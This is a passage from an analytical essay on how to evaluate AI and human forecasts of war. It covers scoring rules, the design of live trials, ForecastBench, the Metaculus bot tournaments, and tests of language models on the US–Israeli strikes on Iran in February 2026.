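Suppose the attack comes in April, and two forecasters had each given April a 20% chance. The first had put 60% on March, 10% on May and 10% on later or never. The second had put 10% on March, 10% on May and 60% on later or never. The logarithmic score gives both the same score, because it uses only the 20%. In the ranked probability score, the first forecaster's squared errors add up to 0.41 and the second's to 0.86. It seems right that the second scores worse, because that forecast would have left the government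 unprepared, while the first would have had it prepared a month too early.

Near misses raise a similar problem. An adversary may strike a different neighbour from the one named, or shell a border town instead of invading. When one of the early critics rescored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and counted adjacent districts as well, the critical success index rose from 0.21 to 0.40. A developer who chooses generous rules afterwards can therefore make a failure look respectable. Clayton wanted the amount of latitude "definitely stated" in advance. Evaluators should set the rules for a strict score and a lenient one before the first forecast, then publish both scores together.

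### Designing a live trial

The best evidence would come from a live trial, in which a system forecasts events that haven't happened yet. Evaluators would first register a list of questions with an outside body. Every week, for each of the 50 pairs, the system would forecast whether A will attack B within a week, a month and six months. The list must stay fixed, so that quiet pairs remain in the trial and every false alarm counts.

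The definition of an attack needs equal care. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an automated search system that decided how questions had turned out. In the 50-pair example, wrongly recording an attack in 0.1% of the quiet weeks would add 2.6 false attacks to the three real ones. Two people who haven't seen the forecasts should therefore check each reported attack against written rules, and a third should settle disagreements. A warning that prevented an attack will still count as a false alarm, so the reviewers should separately list cases where good evidence suggests that a warning prevented one.

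The system would send every forecast to the outside body before a fixed hour, and nobody could alter it afterwards. The time-stamped record should include the model version, its instructions and copies of the pages it read. If the developer replaces the model partway through, the new one should have its own record, since the old results are weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

The rules must also cover missing forecasts. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues counted an unreadable answer to a yes-or-no question as 50%, which did little harm because such answers were extremely rare. But in the 50-pair example, if 1% of the weekly forecasts were missing, filling them in with 50% would worsen the score by 26 bits, more than the system's whole total for the year. Repeating the last valid forecast is better, but the evaluators should report every gap, because a system might fail most often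 when a crisis gives it much more news to process.

A score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other forecasts made on the same questions at the same time. The simplest comparison is the base rate of conflict for each pair of countries, which is higher for India and Pakistan than for most pairs. Another is a statistical model of recent violence. Clayton similarly argued in 1889 that weather forecasts have value only insofar as they beat what anyone could predict from well-known facts about the climate.

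Prediction-market prices are a harder test. A system that can search the web can copy the price, so matching it isn't evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the system the price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on it. Most of the 50 pairs won't have markets, so this comparison will mainly cover crises that already have the public's attention.

Human analysts should answer the questions too, using public sources. Some of them should see the system's forecasts and some should not, because a government will probably use the system alongside its analysts and needs to know whether the combination is better than either alone.

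A single lucky guess can also raise a system's score on many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can top a contest by betting everything on one uncertain event, such as an election, that influences most of the answers. Similarly, if one war draws in four neighbours, a system that happened to expect it will appear to have foreseen five attacks. The trial should cover several separate periods, and its results should be reported both with linked attacks counted as one case and with each attack counted separately. When dozens of systems enter, the winner of the first period has probably been lucky, and we can judge how lucky only from its results in later periods.

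### How long a trial would take

How long a trial must run depends on what it is meant to establish. One year, with 2,597 quiet pair-weeks, is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point either way, or somewhat less precisely if alarms come in runs.

The hit rate takes much longer. If the true rate is near 50%, an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, needs

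1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² = 96 attacks.

At three attacks a year, collecting that many would take 32 years. Accepting a margin of 20 points reduces the requirement to 24 attacks, which would take eight years. If attacks tend to come in linked pairs, these figures may roughly double.

How long it takes to show that a system is better than a rival depends on the rival. The 50-pair system gained 8.5 bits in a year over a base rate that treated all pairs alike, so two or three such years would be convincing. If a market had put the chance at 2% in the 54 weeks when the system put it at 4%, and their forecasts had otherwise been the same, the system would gain only about 0.45 bits a year. At that rate, it would take nearly ten years to reach the 4.3 bits needed for evidence of 20 to 1 in the system's favour.

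Evaluators could shorten the wait by also scoring border clashes and partial mobilisations, separately from wars. If 60 of these occurred each year, the evaluators would have 96 cases in less than two years.

No language model will stay in use for 32 years, or even eight. A long-term trial can therefore test a method of building and running warning systems, but it can give only a rough measure of any one model's performance. Its organisers should publish each year's full record, including every forecast, the bits gained or lost against each rival, and the cost to a few named kinds of user at the lead times they need. Before the trial starts, they should also write down what result after two years would make them stop using the system, because nobody will want to stop using it after a lucky hit.

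## What live forecasting tests show

Live tests avoid most of the leakage that spoils backtests. Nobody seems to have run a live trial of strategic warning on a fixed list of states, but several organisations have run live tests of forecasting in general. In those tests, the gap between machines and people narrowed sharply in 2026.

### How accurate intelligence analysts are

A warning system would have to match or help professional intelligence analysts, and few agencies know how accurate their analysts are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured the accuracy of 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. They found 3,881 judgements in internal reports from March 2005 to December 2011. About 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") and 25% explained something that had happened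 or was under way. The analysts had given a numerical probability for most of the plain forecasts, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

Two outside experts then worked out what had happened. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because they were too vague to score, and a few others for technical reasons. That left 1,514 forecasts.

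The analysts did very well, with probabilities on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. The Brier score was 0.074, with a calibration error of 0.016, a resolution of 0.182 and an uncertainty of 0.240. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182/0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. Including the vague forecasts, with partial marks for the outcomes, would have raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

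The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were too low for events they considered likely and too high for events they considered unlikely. Reading 75% as 90%, 25% as 10%, and 10% as zero removed most of the error. That would be a bad rule for warning, because it would turn a 10% chance of war into zero. The analysts were most underconfident about difficult and important matters, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to professional caution. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analyst training for warning of overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

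In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. They also found that much of the accuracy was lost if readers had to decide for themselves what a word like "likely" meant.

A model's Brier score on other questions isn't comparable with the analysts' 0.074. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened, so they were far more common than attacks. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some of what they chose was easy to predict.

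### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. All its questions have yes-or-no answers. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates by filling templates with data such as share prices, economic statistics and figures from the conflict database ACLED. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

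In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no system had done before.

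Failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, particularly with so little evidence about the superforecasters. They made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute as confirming that the newer systems have not answered any of the same questions.

ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 settled market questions and the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. Cassi's is slightly better, at −0.0220 on its own questions.

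This method assumes that beating the market is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when the price is near 50%. But adjusting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006, so the assumption makes little difference here.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the test understates the superforecasters' skill. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that they worked under severe time pressure and not in teams, with about eight people on each question. A client's basic order gets at least 16 forecasters, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. Developers can also now study the dataset questions, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions, such as whether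 July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data.

These are good objections to the claim that AI systems match the best that people can do, though they don't make the systems any less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted a bias in the other direction. The median of a crowd usually beats its members, so comparing a single model with it favours the humans. Cassi's system shares that advantage because it combines several models. Part of the company's case against parity is also out of date. In April 2026 it called an AI lead on dataset questions noise, because three of four Google DeepMind models had slipped back. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking for those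 questions.

A new round of human forecasts would help more than further argument. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In its early 2026 tournament, the one whose standard prompt favours the status quo, 173 bots competed and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, so luck on those 99 couldn't affect which bots it picked. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

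The score comparing the two teams is logarithmic, and zero means a tie. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for the whole series, including the tournament that followed.

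| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have had a modest lead or the bots a small one. The interval for Q2 2025, from −28.63 to −11.41, is more than twice as wide, with almost the same number of questions. The teams' results therefore became much closer on individual questions as well as on average. Better bots are the obvious reason, but people may also be relying on the same AI tools. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

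In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. This is consistent with the near tie between the teams because the individual ranking added up points, so a bot that missed questions lost ground. The ninth professional averaged 20.57 points per question, and the bot ranked just behind averaged 20.49. In the summer, only four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

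In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. A warning office may likewise do worse by polling every available model than by consulting a few good ones.

These tournaments are the best evidence that AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled people on short-term questions. But a typical question was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, so matching skilled people across all the questions shows little about how well AI forecasters predict war.

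### Do models only repeat the market price?

ForecastBench supplies each market question with the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and some models simply submit that price as their forecast. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price raises models' scores on ForecastBench. The benchmark's index runs from 0 to 100, and answering 50% every time earns 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their adjustments to it lowered the score.

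Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The test used the market price on the due date, although the article describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so the test was a little harsh on the forecasters. Measured against the older price, 69 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard did better than they would have by copying that price.

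*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that also builds forecasting systems, measures how much adding a forecaster's probability improves predictions based on the market price alone. Across 25 rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, adding a model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% per question, and newer models did no better than old ones. The gain for superforecasters was about 9%, but that figure comes from a single round with 23 people and 56 questions.

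ForecastBench ran most of those models itself, with set prompts. Systems with research tools, submitted by outside teams, did modestly better, although the preprint calls that result fragile. A search-enabled warning system would also have research tools, so the headline finding probably understates what such a system could add.

Copying the market price also can't explain the top scores. A system that submitted the live price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, and both Cassi and the superforecasters did better than that. A forecaster with no edge would get a result like Cassi's about 0.4% of the time, and one like the superforecasters' 1.7% of the time. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave these two figures uncorrected because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis began. The superforecasters also had the price for all 90 of their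 market questions, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

Forecasting systems can become heavily dependent on market prices. In a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment summarises, the AI did as well as the market, and its explanation for one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Using a price is sensible when there is one, and a good analyst would do the same. But a system that depends on prices will forecast little risk whenever traders see little risk, and it will have no price to use in an obscure border dispute. Evaluators can easily test for this dependence by blocking prices and commentary about them, then measuring how much the forecasts get worse.

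### Tests on war and political violence

ForecastBench includes questions about conflict, drawn from ACLED. These typically ask whether a country will have more violent events of a given type over a month than its recent average. The institute's July announcement gives no separate score for them, so a system could match superforecasters overall and still forecast violence poorly. The questions also suit countries where fighting is already frequent, and they would hardly cover a first attack across a quiet border.

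Statistical systems have been forecasting conflict for longer than language models have. VIEWS, an academic early-warning system run from Uppsala and Oslo, combines many models trained on data about past conflict and governance to forecast violence for areas within countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) also describes work by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who predicted outbreaks of conflict from the topics in millions of newspaper articles. The topics gave some warning even in countries with no earlier conflict, where past violence is no guide. This is encouraging for a model that reads the news, because it means ordinary reporting contains some evidence before a first outbreak. VIEWS would be a good comparison for such a model in a live trial, because it too needs no market price.

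Nemkova and colleagues' own experiment is mainly of historical interest. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether violence in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent in the following month, for months between 2020 and 2024. They tested the models both with their training alone and with the addition of a summary of three months of news, two measures of its tone, and weekly death counts. They conclude that the added data generally helped GPT-4 but not Llama 2.

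The published figures don't support much confidence in that. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are all identical with and without added data, and its results for Israel with added data are the same as Llama's without it, which suggests a copying error. The models' training data also covered some of the months they were predicting.

If the Sudan figures are right, they are another case in which accuracy is a misleading measure. Without added data, GPT-4 was correct in 75% of months, but its average hit rate across the four categories was exactly 25%, which is what a forecaster gets by giving the same answer every month. With the data, its accuracy fell to 73%, but its average hit rate rose to 38% because it had started to distinguish between months.

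Larger claims exist for systems that governments have used. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, reportedly told an American government client four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that the probability of an invasion was 80%. US military intelligence developed Raven Sentry in Afghanistan to predict insurgent attacks from open sources. It reached about 70% accuracy by 2020, according to a later article by Thomas Spahr, an army colonel, in the US Army War College's journal. Both claims may be true, but neither Rhombus nor the army seems to have published a dated list of forecasts that includes the false alarms, and neither figure can be interpreted without one. The claims are a reason to ask for these records, but should count for very little until they are published.

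### When nobody supplies the question

Tournament organisers do part of a forecaster's work by writing the questions. Suppose 1,000 crises are conceivable in the coming year and four will happen. The organisers write questions about 40 of the 1,000, including three of the four that will happen. A forecaster who receives the list can start from a probability of 3/40, or 7.5%, while someone without it has to start from 0.4%. Being on the list is evidence that a crisis will happen, with a likelihood ratio of about 20, and the forecaster did no work to get it. The fourth crisis doesn't affect anyone's score because no question covered it.

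The Canadian study comes closer to warning, because the analysts chose what to forecast. But the study could score only the forecasts they wrote down. Their unit covered the Middle East in 2011, when popular uprisings overthrew the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. An analyst who never raised the possibility of an uprising would not have scored worse for it, so even an excellent Brier score doesn't show whether the unit anticipated these uprisings.

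Software could address this problem by forecasting every possible attack by one state on another, so that nobody would need to suspect a particular attack in advance. The 193 members of the United Nations form 37,056 ordered pairs of possible attacker and victim. Forecasting each pair every week would take about 1.9 million forecasts a year, which software could produce but no team of analysts could. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 37 false alarms a week. The forecasts would also cover only the kinds of events the designers had thought of. A list of attacks by one state on another would have omitted Hamas's attack in 2023 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, since Hamas is not a state and putting missiles on an ally's territory is not an attack.

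Someone therefore still has to think of new questions, and there is little evidence that models do this well. Good Judgment reports that in its trials models assumed that data existed when it didn't, wrote ambiguous rules for settling questions, and missed the political context that makes a question useful. The company has an interest in that conclusion and gives few details. But its report is consistent with Reber and colleagues' finding that strong models were barely better than chance at naming a second question whose answer would change the forecast for the first.

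Officials also ask questions that tournaments mostly leave out, such as whether the adversary would back down if they called up the reserves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions. De Neufville adds that a decision-maker can do little with the probability of one outcome and needs to know what would raise or lower it. He thinks AI could supply this better than people do, because it can answer follow-up questions quickly and cheaply.

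Both people and machines can be badly wrong when the past is a poor guide. Alexander gives an example from AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but he describes it as part of a run of underestimates going back years. The same weakness could matter in strategic warning, because a surprise attack often involves something the attacker has not done before. But Lee and colleagues found that models in simulated worlds overestimated the probability of rare events, so the error may not always run in the same direction.

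Tournament skill probably carries over better when an official asks the question than when the system has to raise it. If an official asks how likely A is to attack B in the next three months, a top system's answer deserves roughly the same weight as a skilled human generalist's, provided the public record contains some evidence. The tests give much less reason to think that the system would have raised the possibility of an attack without being asked.

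Evaluators could test this directly by withholding the questions. Each month, the system and a team of analysts would separately submit the ten threats they rated most important, each with a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it had happened. The limit of ten would stop either side from listing everything. A panel that had not seen the lists would later record which serious crises had occurred, and evaluators would count how many of them each side had named in time. They could compare both sides with a list of the ten countries that had the most violence in the past year, since predicting more violence there takes little skill.

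The analysts and the system should also forecast each other's questions before the outcomes are known. Suppose the analysts list a coup that the system left out, and the system gives it a 30% chance once it sees the question. If the coup happens, the system was able to estimate the danger but had failed to look for it. If the system had given it a 1% chance, better searching for threats would not have been enough.

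## The strikes on Iran in February 2026 as a test case

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to a US official quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026), they carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Forecasting tournaments rarely cover events like this. The war also began after the training cutoffs of the models then in use. People had been publishing probabilities for weeks beforehand, so there are forecasts to check against what happened.

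### The public signs

The military build-up was easy to see. In late January Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, reported in *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) that President Trump was calling military action possible. The group was already asking whether the United States would strike Iran before April. On 10 February ACAPS, which analyses crises for aid organisations, noted in *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026) that the United States was positioning more forces in the region than during the 12-day war of June 2025, when it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

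Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo* reported that the US sent more than 150 additional aircraft after 17 February, mostly cargo planes and tankers, and called the resulting US presence the largest in the region since the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Meanwhile the two governments held talks in Muscat on 6 February and in Geneva on 17 February. After the second meeting, according to MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets*, Vice President JD Vance said Iran was not yet willing to acknowledge Trump's "red lines". On 19 February Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal. At the third meeting, in Geneva on 26 February, Omani mediators reported "significant progress", but the talks ended without an agreement. By the next day Britain was withdrawing its diplomats from Iran and the shipping company Maersk was diverting vessels. The attack came on the ninth day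 of Trump's deadline.

A government that wants to frighten an opponent into a deal will send much the same force as one that plans to attack, so the size of the force could not show whether an attack was planned. The refueling tankers may have been better evidence than the aircraft carriers, because a bombing campaign needs tankers more than a show of force does.

The talks were weak evidence that no attack was planned. After the strikes, The Jerusalem Post cited an Israeli defence official who had told Reuters that planners set the launch date weeks in advance. If the official was right, the third meeting, and perhaps the second, took place after the date was set. Trump could still have cancelled the attack, so the talks were not necessarily a pretence.

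The attack also followed a false alarm. *MEIWeekly* (Middle East Institute, NUS, 2026), covering 16 to 20 February, cited multiple reports that US forces were ready to strike as early as that weekend, though Trump had not decided. No attack came until the following weekend. Like Marwan's message of April 1973, the reports were good strategic warning despite being poor tactical warning.

### What the prediction markets expected

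Polymarket traders could bet on whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates. MNI reported the prices for 18 February. The prices for 22 and 25 February come from an anonymous tracking site, *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026), and deserve a little more caution.

| Date of price | Strike by 28 Feb | By 15 March | By 31 March | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb | – | – | 60% | 75% (end of December) |
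| 22 Feb | 20% | – | – | – |
| 25 Feb | 10% | 47% | 61% | 69% (30 June) |

Other reports fit these figures. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) put the odds on 23 February at 2% for a strike that day and 13% for a strike by 27 February. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will the US strike Iran by the end of February?* stood at 16% around the same time.

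The passage of time explains nearly all of the fall in the odds on the 28 February contract between 22 and 25 February. Six full days remained on the evening of 22 February and three on the evening of 25 February. If the chance of an attack is the same every day and is 20% over six days, it is about 11% over three. The tracking site, however, interpreted the falling odds on 25 February as a sign that traders expected a deal.

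Traders also had little idea which day the strikes would begin. On 25 February they gave a 10% chance of a strike in the next three days and a further 37% chance in the fifteen days after that, or roughly 3% a day in both periods. The odds of a strike by the end of March hardly moved in the last week before the strikes. We would expect this pattern when the preparations are public and the date is secret.

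The market therefore gave strategic warning but almost no tactical warning. That would have been enough for many users. An airline that reroutes flights when the probability reaches 0.2% would have acted by 18 February, and so would a government that calls up reservists at 10%, provided it could afford to keep them in uniform for weeks.

On Metaculus, 402 people forecast *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?*, which resolved yes. The question page lists eleven factors and marks eight as making an attack more likely and three as making it less likely. That count means little because at least two of the eight describe the same US build-up, and another is the price of oil, which mostly reflects what other people expected.

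### Bets that came too late to help

Some traders may have known the date of the strikes in advance. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes six newly created Polymarket accounts that together earned about $1.2 million from bets on a strike by 28 February, placed in the hours before the attack.

Hundreds of millions of dollars were staked on the question, so some accounts were bound to bet on the right date, and people looked for them only afterwards. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* offers a fairer test because it looks at long-shot bets on military events in general. At most one in three of these bets should succeed, but more than half do. That is suspicious, although a few events could account for many of the winning bets. One trader staked almost $4,000 on a US strike on Iran in June 2025, placing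 the last bet an hour before the attack, and won over $20,000.

If such bets move the price, a model that copies the price on the last evening will appear to have foreseen the attack. Its forecast would be correct, but too late for a government to change its policy. Evaluators who let models use market prices should therefore score forecasts made at least a week before the attack separately from those made in the last hours.

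### Did any bots forecast the war?

Two of the comments on the Manifold question carry a robot symbol and seem to come from automated accounts. One, posted around 10 February, called the price of 29% "significantly overpriced" and suggested 8–12%. Its main argument was that the United States very rarely attacks a country in the same month as productive talks with it. This leaves out the most relevant case, the US bombing of Iran in June 2025, about a month after the last round of talks that spring. The other comment, posted a few days later, predicted that the price would drift down towards 10%.

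The logarithmic score penalises the bot's 10% forecast by 3.3 bits when the event happens, and the market's 29% by 1.8 bits. The difference of 1.5 bits is too small to show that the bot was a worse forecaster than the crowd. The bot's reasoning is more informative, because an instruction to favour the status quo would encourage reasoning of that kind. Human traders reasoned from precedent too. One pointed out that Trump had a history of striking before an ultimatum ran out, and another replied that he also had a history of backing down.

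The Metaculus bot tournament of spring 2026, which ran from 7 January to 15 April and included geopolitics, may offer more evidence. Metaculus published combined results for all 297 questions, with none for Iran separately. Its breakdown by type of question is mildly discouraging, because whether a war will start is a yes-or-no question. The bot team trailed the professionals on 63 yes-or-no questions, with a score of −2.51, and led on 21 numerical ones, with 3.47. Metaculus itself gives little weight to such small samples. Anyone with access to the individual forecasts could check whether the tournament included a question about a strike and what the bots answered.

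### Four chatbots pressed for a date

On 25 February The Jerusalem Post reported that it had asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to name the exact day the United States would attack Iran. The newspaper described the exercise as a test of how chatbots behave under pressure, not a prediction of an attack.

Claude refused at first, on the grounds that even the decision-makers did not know. When pressed, it gave odds of 40% to 45% for its most likely scenario, a limited strike followed by a pause, and named early to mid-March as the most dangerous period. After another prompt, it chose the weekend of 7 and 8 March. Gemini began with a calendar of diplomatic events and ended with a window between the evenings of 4 and 6 March. ChatGPT answered 1 March, then changed this to 3 March after a longer search. Grok named 28 February if the Geneva talks failed, and a newer version gave the same date.

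Three days later Grok's prediction turned out to be right, and it spread widely on X, the social network closely tied to Grok.

Suppose the attack was equally likely to fall on any of the 14 days from 26 February to 11 March. The four chatbots' final answers covered seven of those days: 28 February and 3 to 8 March. If all four were guessing, the chance that one of them would be right was 50%, or 57% with ChatGPT's first answer included. If one of them could predict the date perfectly, the chance was 100%. A correct answer from the group is therefore at most twice as likely if one chatbot can predict the date as it is if none can. This likelihood ratio of at most 2 is lower than the ratio for a single call-up of reservists in the earlier example.

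A random guess from Grok had only a 1 in 14 chance of being right, but nobody had singled out Grok beforehand. Its second answer adds little evidence because it came from a closely related model that drew on much the same news.

The other three had a reasonable basis for choosing March. Trump's deadline fell between 1 and 6 March, and Reuters had quoted a senior US official saying the forces would not all be in place until mid-March. The attack came before either date. Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, when it expected Egypt not to attack until its bombers arrived.

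The Jerusalem Post observed that the answers grew more specific as the questioner pushed, although the situation itself had become no clearer. This is a serious fault in strategic warning, because officials also push for specific answers. Claude's middle answer, which gave a probability and identified a dangerous period, was probably the most useful of the exercise, but the questioner refused to accept it.

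### Five models and a file of news

In March 2026 a group of researchers ran a much more detailed test of language models on the outbreak of the war. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check later. At each point, five models received a file of news published up to then and gave a probability for each question.

The models could not search. The researchers gave them a file of articles about the crisis from 12 news outlets, so the test measures how models read a crisis that someone else has already found. Each file put the newest articles first and included up to 2,000 characters of each. The first file held 158 articles. By the last point there were 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest to keep the file within a fixed length. They removed articles with matching titles but kept different outlets' reports of the same event.

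The table shows two of the forecasts dated 27 February, the day before the attack. The probabilities are calculated from the study's published scores.

| Model | The US will strike Iran | The US could put sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

All five models described a strike as likely. Several wrote that the deployment had grown too large for Trump to withdraw it without a concession, and Claude called it "a trap of Trump's own making". The argument is sensible, but applied to the Soviet build-up against Poland in 1980, it would have wrongly predicted an invasion.

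Three of the five models also thought it more likely than not that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 pointed to the reported progress in Geneva and concluded that Trump seemed to want leverage. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because neither question had a deadline and the United States could have negotiated for another month before attacking. But the models' probabilities for the two answers add up to between 126% and 140%, and an official who asked only the second question would have been much less alarmed than one who asked only the first. The Brier score is 0.04 for the first question and 0.29 for the second, and the second score is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

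The answers were even more reassuring when the researchers asked a more open question, how the conflict was most likely to be resolved. Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. GPT-5.4's most likely path was a narrow nuclear agreement mediated by Oman, followed by technical talks in Vienna. The wording invites such an answer because it asks for a resolution. But GPT-5.4, given the same file, also put the chance of a US strike at 75%, and someone who read only its answer about the settlement might not have learned that.

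Once the war had begun, the models predicted its economic effects better than political decisions. They scored 0.79 on oil, gas and shipping, where 1 is perfect, and 0.67 on the spread of the war and what leaders would do. Their worst error was giving, on average, an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its commitments under the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Iran had not done so by the time of writing.

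The study scores each forecast by subtracting the gap between the probability and the outcome from 1, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.68, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that confident answers can inflate the score. GPT-5.4 came last, with 0.63 against 0.73 to 0.75 for the others, and this may partly reflect its more cautious forecasts.

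### Did the outcome leak into the test?

The study's main protection against leakage is that the war came after the models' training cutoffs. This does not prevent leaks through the questions or the news files, and there are signs of both.

One question dated 27 February asks whether the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign that began the next day, signals a broader conflict. Whoever wrote the question knew about the war, and any model that reads it learns that the United States has announced a military operation. The five answers to it, from 75% to 90%, are therefore worthless as forecasts of the outbreak. The leak does not affect the other two questions from that day, because they do not mention the operation and the models received each question separately.

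The second sign is in the news files. For 28 February, after the first strikes on Iran, the researchers print five answers on whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer states that Mojtaba Khamenei has succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the researchers date to 3 March. It also gives a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate, even though it cites Fox News reports that Iran had already struck US bases in five countries with missiles.

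The later information most likely came from a news page that its editors updated after publication. The researchers selected articles by publication time, but for many of them they had to follow a link and fetch the text from the live page. They may instead have printed an answer from a later point by mistake, but the answer describes its articles as running from late January to late February, and a file from 3 March would have opened with news from March. Training memory is the least likely explanation, given the cutoffs. Whatever the cause, the answer should not count because it contains later information.

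The other four answers to the same question describe the American strikes as something that might still happen, so these models either did not use the later material or did not have access to it. Their estimates of the chance of Iranian retaliation ranged from 80% to 90%. Removing Claude's answer would barely change the average.

The forecasts of 27 February are harder to judge, because the researchers built that file in the same way. A model that had read about the war would hardly have given diplomacy a 60% chance, which is some evidence that GPT-5.4, Qwen and Gemini saw nothing of it. Claude's case is more doubtful, because it was the most confident of a strike and used later information at the next point. The quoted part of its explanation for 27 February refers to nothing later, but that does not rule out a leak. Searching the file of 158 articles for events after 27 February could settle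 the matter.

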